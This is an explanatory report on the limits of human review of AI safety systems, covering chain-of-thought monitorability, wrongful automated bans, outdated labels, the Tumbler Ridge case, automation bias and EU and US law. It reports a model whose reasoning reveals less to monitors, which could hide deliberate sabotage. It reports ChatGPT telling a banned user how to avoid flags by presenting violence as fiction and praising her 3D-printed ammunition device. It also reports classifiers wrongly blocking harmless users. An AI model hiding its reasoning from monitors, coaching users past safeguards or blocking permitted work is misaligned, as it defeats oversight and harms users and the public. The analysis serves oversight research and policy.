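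*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (2025) recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability declines during training, a company might return to an earlier version of the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive method in which a language model rates the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A more direct test is to have a model misbehave in a controlled setting and count how often a monitor notices.

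The concern is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability had decreased. Monitorability is how much a model's reasoning reveals when something is wrong. The decline therefore makes the shortage of incriminating text in Astra's reasoning weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring in response to the 2026 incidents involving its AI agents. That monitoring can still use the agents' actions as evidence, though actions alone revealed much less in OpenAI's tests of o3. A less informative chain of thought should therefore weaken Astra's misalignment monitor without making it useless. A topic classifier that checks whether a user's request involves biology, however, doesn't need the chain of thought.

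Korbak and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring only as an addition to other safeguards, and warn that it could create "a false sense of safety". They also argue that accuracy alone does not determine whether a monitor is good enough. A monitor with many false alarms may work well if a false alarm only makes the model try again. One that performs well on ordinary cases may fail against an attacker or a model trying to hide what it is doing. A monitor that is adequate for catching an agent's careless mistakes could therefore be inadequate as the main defence against deliberate sabotage.

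### Users whom a system wrongly flags

When an automated system wrongly restricts a person's account, that person needs someone who can review the decision. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show that mistakes at AI developers are common enough for this to matter.

If each of the 42,000 reversals corrected a mistake, at least 0.4% of the company's 11.4 million bans were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because few users appealed and about 10.6% of those appeals succeeded. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people lost their accounts by mistake. That estimate is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some innocent people may have given up, missed the notice or lost their appeals.

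Individual cases, such as OpenAI's ban of the security researcher log4j, are harder to judge. He could at least take his complaint to the press. Someone without an audience has only the company's appeal process, and OpenAI does not say who reviews its appeals. If the reviewer is a model trained on the same labels as the one that issued the ban, it may repeat the mistake. Workers at Meta describe a related problem on its platforms, where users cannot reach anyone who could reverse a decision.

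Some users may not know there is anything to appeal. A programmer whose harmless work triggered Astra's stricter cybersecurity setting might notice only that ChatGPT had become less helpful. A banned user at least knows that the company has made a decision. A wrong risk rating might last longer than a wrong ban because the user has no reason to challenge it.

Developers accept some of these errors deliberately, as OpenAI did with its cautious biology policy for ChatGPT agent. This is reasonable when the error is one refused answer and the alternative is help with a biological weapon, but it is harder to defend when the content is much less dangerous.

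OpenAI's trusted access programme lets some biologists avoid repeated refusals. It suits people who work at institutions with biosafety controls and can describe their research in advance. Students and independent researchers may have equally good reasons for asking but find it harder to pass the vetting, so they depend more on appeals. The company also depends on appeals, because software that wrongly blocks a harmless user records the case as a success and may keep doing so until someone complains or an auditor checks.

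### Labels that go out of date

Automated safety systems are trained on human reviewers' past decisions, so they still depend on human judgment long after people stop reviewing individual cases. A company that removes most of its reviewers loses its main source of new training labels, while slang, methods of abuse and its own products keep changing. Meta trained its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions, so it takes this risk if it replaces too many reviewers.

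The company may not notice when a classifier's performance declines. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations in a test set that people labelled two years ago. A fifth of harmful conversations now use new wording, and the classifier catches only half of those. Its real recall has fallen to 86% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%), but it still scores 95% on the old test set.

Having people label the conversations that the classifier flags would only partly solve this problem. They would never see the conversations it misses, so the next version would learn little about them. If the classifier labelled the training examples itself, the next version could also learn its mistakes.

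The ChatGPT agent card gives a small example of how an old answer key can mislead. The agent scored lower than o3 on a test of short factual questions, 91.4% against 95.4%. OpenAI staff investigated by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, such as inaccurate information on Wikipedia. An automated grader would have kept marking those answers wrong. The test concerned facts, not safety, but a fixed set of safety labels could mislead a company in the same way.

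Models that read a written policy depend less on old labels, but someone still has to notice that the policy needs to change. The company also needs recent, reliably labeled cases to check whether the model applies the new wording correctly.

OpenAI has several ways to bring in new human judgments. It says it will use findings from its staff's manual investigations to improve automated detection, and it pays outside researchers to report jailbreaks. It also plans to revisit its assumptions about biological threats as conditions change, for example if more laboratories start running experiments for remote customers. These measures are better at finding new attacks than at finding harmless users whom the system has started to block, since the jailbreak bounty doesn't cover false alarms.

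A company could check for both missed dangers and false alarms by having people label a small random sample of recent traffic and a larger sample of cases near the threshold. The random sample would contain very few dangerous conversations but many harmless ones, so it would be most useful for detecting a rise in false alarms. Reviewers would have to label the cases before seeing how the model classified them, or they might repeat its mistakes.

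## How well do human reviewers perform?

Appeals, new labels and random checks can correct an automated system's mistakes only if the people doing them judge better than the software did, and they don't always. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best-known test case for human review at a frontier AI developer.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. She discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, according to a Mother Jones investigation summarised in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and the company sent it to human reviewers.

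O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the case. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

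After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after her name became public. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her, on the second account, how to avoid another flag by presenting violence as fiction and leaving out real places. In the months before the attack, ChatGPT also praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later suggested how to improve it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

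On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school. She wounded about 25 others and then killed herself. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports that two days later, OpenAI asked the British Columbia government how to reach the federal police. The company has since set up direct contact with the police.

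### Criteria, judgment or authority

Marc Miller, Canada's culture minister, called the case "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. That fairly describes June 2025, when the software found the account and people decided how to respond. It leaves out the second account, which OpenAI's software failed to recognise as a banned user's and which apparently raised no alarm that reached anyone.

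The people who made the June decision may have applied their criteria correctly. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Van Rootselaar attacked eight months later, so even a reviewer who had foreseen the date could have concluded that the danger was not imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria, which suggests that the old criteria were at least partly responsible for the decision not to refer it.

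The victims' lawyers blame the company's managers instead. In complaints described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. They claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role.

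If the lawyers are right, the reviewers judged the danger well but lacked the authority to act on it, and better training would not have helped them. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgment calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. So the staff who read a flagged conversation may not have the final say, even when publicity is not a concern.

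Outsiders can't yet settle the dispute. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ordered most of the sealed court material to become public on 8 December. The ChatGPT conversations should show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read in June 2025, but probably not who argued for what. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about its policies and practices. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is contesting that order in court.

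Anyone who reads those conversations now knows that an attack followed. Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people who have learned the outcome of an event overestimate how predictable it was. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lawyers point out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that daily use fell from about 30 messages to about three starting in November 2025. The drop came months after the review, so it cannot explain the June decision, but a company counting messages would have seen less activity as the attack approached.

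It is also uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that local police already knew of Van Rootselaar because they had been to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also built a Roblox game that simulated a mall shooting. A police officer who knew about the chats, the fire and the game would have known much more than OpenAI's reviewers did. But the police could also have visited, found no grounds for an arrest and left.

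### The new referral criteria

OpenAI's new criteria, which do not require a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, may predate the shooting. In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary dated the company's work on them with outside experts to "several months" earlier. OpenAI may therefore have had better criteria while its old decision still stood. New criteria apply only to new flags unless someone reopens old cases. The office of Canada's AI minister said in September that OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases.

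A referral criterion works much like a classifier's threshold. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a user will carry out an attack, *B* the harm that a referral would prevent if the user is dangerous, and *C* the harm that a needless referral would do. A referral is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a company considers a missed attacker 99 times as bad as a needless police visit, it should refer anyone whose probability of attacking is above 1% to the police. Two reviewers may agree that a user has a 5% chance of attacking but disagree about calling the police, because they weigh the two harms differently. Training in threat assessment can improve reviewers' estimates of the probability of an attack, but the company has to choose how to weigh the harms.

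Even specialists estimate *p* badly. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for almost 25,000 people. Among those rated moderate or high risk by instruments for predicting violence, 41% later committed violence. Most came from prisons or psychiatric services, where violence is far more common than among ChatGPT users, and the assessors usually had case files and could interview the people they assessed. OpenAI's reviewers have a chat log, so their predictions are probably worse.

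OpenAI's 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026 come to about two a day. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by outcome, so the number doesn't show whether referrals rose after the change or how many led the police to a real threat. The Community Safety Report planned for early 2027 could answer this if OpenAI includes what the police found and how many escalated cases it declined to refer. Publishing only the number of referrals would give OpenAI an incentive to send more people to the police, whether or not they were dangerous.

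### Watching a machine that is usually right

Psychologists and engineers studied people who supervise machines long before chatbots existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft, is still the standard account of what goes wrong. In its account, designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

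Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The skill needed to take over fades without practice, so an operator who rarely intervenes will be less able to do so when needed. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. A developer that automates all but the hardest 1% of its decisions faces the same difficulty, because its remaining reviewers no longer learn from the easy cases.

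Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students using it missed the problem about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

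Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, make the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
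| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of earlier research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer who can see the first verdict may therefore add less protection than a company expects.

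This research applies most directly to appeals. A reviewer who opens a banned user's file already knows that the software found a violation, and may look for reasons to agree. The research explains much less about Tumbler Ridge, where the employees who urged calling the police had read the conversations and taken them seriously.

### Why people miss rare cases

Reviewers who read a queue of flags can also miss real harm. When the harm is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and a reviewer who has dismissed 200 harmless conversations may dismiss the next one too quickly.

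In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects, much as a security officer searches a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Radiologists also miss cancers more often when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added cases with known diagnoses to the normal work of a breast screening clinic, where few women have cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these cases, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer.

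Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, as if someone had raised a classifier's threshold. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object does not get worse. Sending reviewers more accurate flags may therefore improve their judgment as well as save them time. In the earlier illustrative example, a second automated check raised the share of dangerous conversations in the queue from about 1% to nearly half. At that rate, reviewers should miss fewer of the dangerous conversations they read, which would offset some of those that the second check wrongly clears.

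Searching a picture is different from interpreting a conversation, however, and rarity can also make people stricter. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of faces and asked which were threatening. As the threatening faces became rarer, people began to call neutral faces threatening. The same thing happened when they picked out unethical research proposals. A reviewer who sees few real threats might overlook one or start treating bad jokes as threats. Outsiders can't tell which happens at OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither publishes its reviewers' error rates.

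### People and AI working together

Many companies combine people and software because they expect the pair to outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. For each result, they compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI system.

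On average, the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The combinations did beat people working without AI, with an effect size of 0.64. A company that compares its assisted reviewers only with unassisted ones could therefore report a large improvement even when the software would have done better by itself.

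Combinations performed worse on decision tasks, such as classifying an image or spotting a fake, with an effect size of −0.27. Reviewing flagged accounts is also a decision task. On creative tasks, such as writing text, combinations gained 0.19 on average, but only about a tenth of the results came from these tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

It mattered even more which partner was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI system, adding the system improved on the people alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the system outperformed the people, adding them made the result worse, with an effect size of −0.54. Two of the experiments illustrate the difference:

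| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when to trust the software, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not, and they overruled it when it was right.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI system's suggestion before making the final decision on every case. In moderation at a large company, by contrast, software settles most cases and people review the rest. That arrangement could do better than the average in the meta-analysis if the remaining cases are ones people judge well, such as a conversation that depends on local slang. It will do worse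 if the software passes on cases that are hard for everyone.

### The accuracy of content moderators

Social media companies have disclosed a little about how often their reviewers are wrong. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a New York University report, Barrett (2020) applied that rate to the three million items Facebook's reviewers received each day and estimated that they made about 300,000 mistakes daily.

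The working conditions explain some of those mistakes. Moderators told the Guardian in 2017 that they often had about ten seconds to decide on a post. A careful investigator at an AI company may have three weeks of messages to read and would need far longer, so Facebook's error rate is a poor guide to how well that investigator can perform.

Some of the errors may also be disagreements. In *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had about ten crowdworkers judge whether each of more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack. Their agreement scored 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even insults are open to interpretation, as are threats in a story. A company can reduce the problem by combining several people's verdicts, but that multiplies the cost of each case.

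Direct comparisons with language models give mixed results. When OpenAI proposed GPT-4 as a moderator in 2023, it found in its own test that the model labelled content about as well as people with light training, but worse than experienced, well-trained moderators. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) compared people and models on 1,500 videos that advertisers might want to avoid. Human reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98 and the best model 0.91, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The human reviewers cost dozens of times as much as the cheaper models. The researchers worked for Zefr, which sells this kind of review, and the models they tested are now well out of date.

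Meta's more recent tests, by contrast, favoured its language models. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Zefr's reviewers were specialists with a narrow task, whereas Meta's have to apply a long list of rules to an enormous range of posts. OpenAI's result also suggests that training explains much of the difference. The human accuracy that models are measured against therefore varies, and a company can lower it by rushing its reviewers or hiring cheaper ones.

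None of these comparisons tested the decision at issue in Tumbler Ridge, which was whether to refer someone to the police. An investigator making that decision has to predict what a stranger will do, whereas a moderator labeling a video decides what it shows, and colleagues can check that label the same day.

### What reviewers need

Human review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer has information that the software lacked, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history. A reviewer who sees only the sentence that triggered the flag is doing the same job as the software, but more slowly. Reviewers also need more than ten seconds to use the extra information.

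Companies can limit automation bias by controlling what reviewers see first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants liked this design less than the easier ones. For bans and appeals, a company could hide the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. This would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the reviewer would still know that something had triggered the review.

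In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009), a leading critic and a leading defender of expert intuition, agreed that people develop sound intuition only where there are regular patterns to learn and they find out whether they were right. Chess players and firefighters have both. Moderators can have both for routine cases if the company regularly checks their decisions. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert when the targets became rare again. A company could do the same by mixing known dangerous conversations into its reviewers' queue.

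Referrals are much harder to learn from. Reviewers rarely find out what happened to a user they decided not to report, unless the user's name appears in the news. If they report a user and no attack follows, the police may have prevented one or visited someone harmless. Threat assessment specialists can partly make up for this with experience from schools, prisons and policing, which is a good reason for OpenAI to involve them in difficult cases.

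Time and expertise make little difference if nobody has to act on the reviewer's conclusion. In June 2025 about a dozen people discussed Van Rootselaar's account, so haste was probably not the main problem. A company could let its trained investigators refer users to the police themselves and require any manager who overrules them to record the reasons. This would produce more needless police visits, because the most worried investigator might decide the case. But it would leave a record that the company could later compare with what the user did, giving its reviewers feedback they otherwise lack.

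## What does the law require people to decide?

Neither European nor American law generally requires a person to decide whether a chatbot may give an answer. The strongest rules on human involvement are European and concern restrictions on a user's account. They mostly help the user after the restriction has taken effect.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that carry, store or search for other people's information. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, for free, about decisions such as removing a post or closing an account. Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Software may therefore make the original decision, provided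 that people are involved when the user complains. The supervision requirement is loose, since one employee could supervise software that drafts thousands of replies.

It is unclear how far this rule applies to ChatGPT. Article 20 is in a part of the DSA that applies only to online platforms, which store what their users provide and spread it to the public. A private chat does not do this. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Some features around the chatbot look more like a platform, such as the GPT Store, where people publish their own versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its DSA report for 2025 that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but did not specify which.

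OpenAI has become vaguer about appeals. Its DSA report for 2024 stated that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations, but its general moderation policy of May 2026 says only that the company "may reassess" a decision.

The designation brings further duties from January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, users' mental well-being, fundamental rights and public security. It must also undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. But the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it's unclear whether these duties cover ordinary chats that never search the web. They think the chat function could count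 as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does, auditors could examine how OpenAI flags conversations and bans users. OpenAI could still respond to a risk they found by adding another classifier, because the duty to reduce risks doesn't specify human review.

### Publishing an error rate

Article 15 of the DSA applies more widely, requiring all but the smallest intermediary services, including search engines, to report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must describe any automated tools and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", according to Prighter's copy of the Act.

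In its report for 2024, OpenAI said its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test that combined precision and recall. That figure doesn't show the model's error rate, since a score that rises from 0.50 to 0.71 and one that rises from 0.60 to 0.85 have both improved by about 42%. OpenAI also said that people "typically" identified the individual violations behind a ban through manual review, while software counted the violations and sent the warnings. The account pauses that OpenAI announced in October 2026 may not work this way.

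In the report for 2025, OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions of the service, and counted each action separately when one piece of content led to several. The number of suspensions in its data is therefore larger than the number of people who lost access.

The duty to publish an error rate creates some work for people. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that counting a system's actions cannot show which were mistakes, because identifying mistakes takes human judgment. A company that takes Article 15 seriously therefore needs people to check a sample of its software's decisions. Article 15 doesn't set a sample size or a maximum error rate.

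### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a chatbot provider whether or not it runs a platform. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so users don't have to object before it protects them.

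Suspending an account can be such a decision, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR quo vadis*, a legal commentary on draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators. The EDPB (2025) adds in the guidelines that the DSA's rules on complaints and suspensions do not affect people's GDPR rights. A banned ChatGPT user may therefore have a right to a human decision even if Article 20 of the DSA does not apply.

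Article 22 has three important limits. The first is that the decision must affect the person significantly enough. A single blocked answer would rarely do so, but a permanent ban from a tool that someone needs for work probably would. A 24-hour suspension is harder to classify.

The second limit is that the rule has exceptions. GDPRLocal's *Automated Decision Making Overview of GDPR Article 22* lists three: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A provider could argue that it cannot perform its contracts with hundreds of millions of users unless software bans the abusive ones. If a regulator accepted that argument, the provider would still have to let the user contest the ban and obtain human intervention, but this would happen after the ban instead of before it.

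Third, the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can avoid it by involving a person, though a token reviewer is not enough. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An employee who has ten seconds per case and no power to overrule the software would do badly on most of these.

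The SCHUFA ruling may narrow this loophole further. The court treated the agency's credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender made the final choice. By analogy, a classifier's score might count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. But SCHUFA sold its scores to separate companies, and a court might not extend the reasoning to a score that a chatbot provider uses internally.

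A Dutch case shows what a user can get from these rules. In October 2023, Danny Mekić criticised the European Commission on X, which then hid his account from search suggestions without telling him. Golunova (2024) reports in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that the court found X in breach of its duty under the DSA to explain such a restriction. According to Pinsent Masons, the court also ordered X to disclose how its software had reached the decision, including any "reputation scores", with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. The dispute continued until at least April 2026, when an appeal court ordered X to give a user extensive access to his data (Digital Policy Alert, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*, 2026).

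Mekić's case is encouraging for banned chatbot users, because hiding an account from search suggestions is much milder than banning its owner. However, Mekić mainly won information, and getting it took two and a half years.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the rule that deals most directly with the weaknesses of human reviewers. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. It also names automation bias as a tendency that the people overseeing a system must be able to keep in mind. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

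The high-risk category includes AI systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as safety components in regulated products. Moderating a chatbot's conversations is not on the list, so Article 14 doesn't ordinarily apply to a developer's own classifiers or account bans. The EU has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

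*When is a decision automated?* explains that protection under the GDPR depends on whether a decision is solely automated, while protection under the AI Act depends on whether the system is high-risk. A decision to ban a user from a chatbot can therefore be fully automated and still fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act, even though the article covers credit-scoring software that only advises a bank employee. Where Article 14 does apply, human oversight may not be enough. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that oversight can fail to protect people, or make matters worse for them, unless someone keeps assessing whether it works.

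Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra have separate duties. If a model poses systemic risks, its developer must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from 2025, describes how a developer can comply. It lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard, so it encourages automated safety systems. It also provides for outside evaluators, but they assess the model and its safeguards, not what happened to a particular user.

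### State laws in the US

The American laws on frontier models and companion chatbots rely mostly on publication.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power; those with over $500 million in annual revenue have more duties | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and notice to the state of critical safety incidents |
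| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services, and additional protections for minors |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

None of the three requires a person to review a flagged conversation, a ban or an appeal. Illinois' SB 315 appears to take a similar approach, with outside audits of the developer's safety measures. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own plan, but a company whose plan leaves every ban to software would pass the audit by following it.

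SB 243 comes closest to addressing cases in which a chatbot's user is in danger, but software can do everything it requires. Automatic messages urging a user to seek help, like those OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine, could satisfy the duty to refer users to crisis services even if no person read the conversation. The law also requires a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and it allows injured users to sue.

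SB 53 requires a developer that discovers a critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, as events like a harmful loss of control over a model or a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people. A single user's apparent plan for a shooting would not normally qualify.

### Reporting a dangerous user

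The EU has a broader duty of this kind. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A suspicion is a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent" risk that OpenAI required in June 2025. The article applies to ChatGPT only if storing private conversations makes it a hosting service, and its designation as a search engine doesn't settle that question. The article also doesn't specify whether software or a person forms the suspicion.

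OpenAI had to decide for itself whether to share data from the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account with the authorities. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that the company's privacy policy for users outside the EU and the US allowed it to share data with authorities to protect the public but did not oblige it to. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the law had not kept pace, and she has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for crimes arising from their technology. This was still a request in September 2026. Such an amendment could make companies more careful, but it would not by itself determine who must read a flagged conversation.

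Sharma's province, British Columbia, also went to court on 21 September 2026, when it and the local school district sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists claims of negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The plaintiffs want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent it from happening again. Tom's Hardware reports that they are also demanding the attacker's chat logs and safety changes to ChatGPT.

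The first dispute may be over where the case should be heard. Sharma says the province filed in California because that is where OpenAI decided not to call the police. OpenAI has argued that the separate suits by victims' families should be heard in British Columbia. Damages there would probably be much smaller, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

A negligence ruling against OpenAI would pressure every developer to act when its reviewers find a threat, but it could also discourage human review. The province's complaint is strong partly because OpenAI employees read the chats. If software alone had scanned them, OpenAI could argue that nobody at the company knew about the threat. Courts could prevent this by treating a serious automated flag as proof that the company knew, but a developer with thousands of false alarms would then have reason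 to report many harmless people. The families' lawyers claim that OpenAI kept silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands".

The complaint also challenges the model's design, including an instruction in OpenAI's published guidelines to "assume best intentions". The remedy would be to change how ChatGPT responds, which would not add work for reviewers.

### The suits by eight states

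Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026, and these suits also mainly target design. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that a company has endangered residents' health and safety. Nebraska also cites its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

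The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT deals with young users. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. Another demand would require OpenAI to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. These demands concern the product and its marketing, and OpenAI could probably meet most of those about young users with more automation, such as age prediction and stricter filters. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and pointed to protections the company had already introduced for younger users. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

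### One automatic ban under both systems

Suppose a chatbot provider's software permanently bans a freelance translator because the crime novel she is translating contains detailed threats. Nobody at the company has read the conversation, and she has a deadline on Friday.

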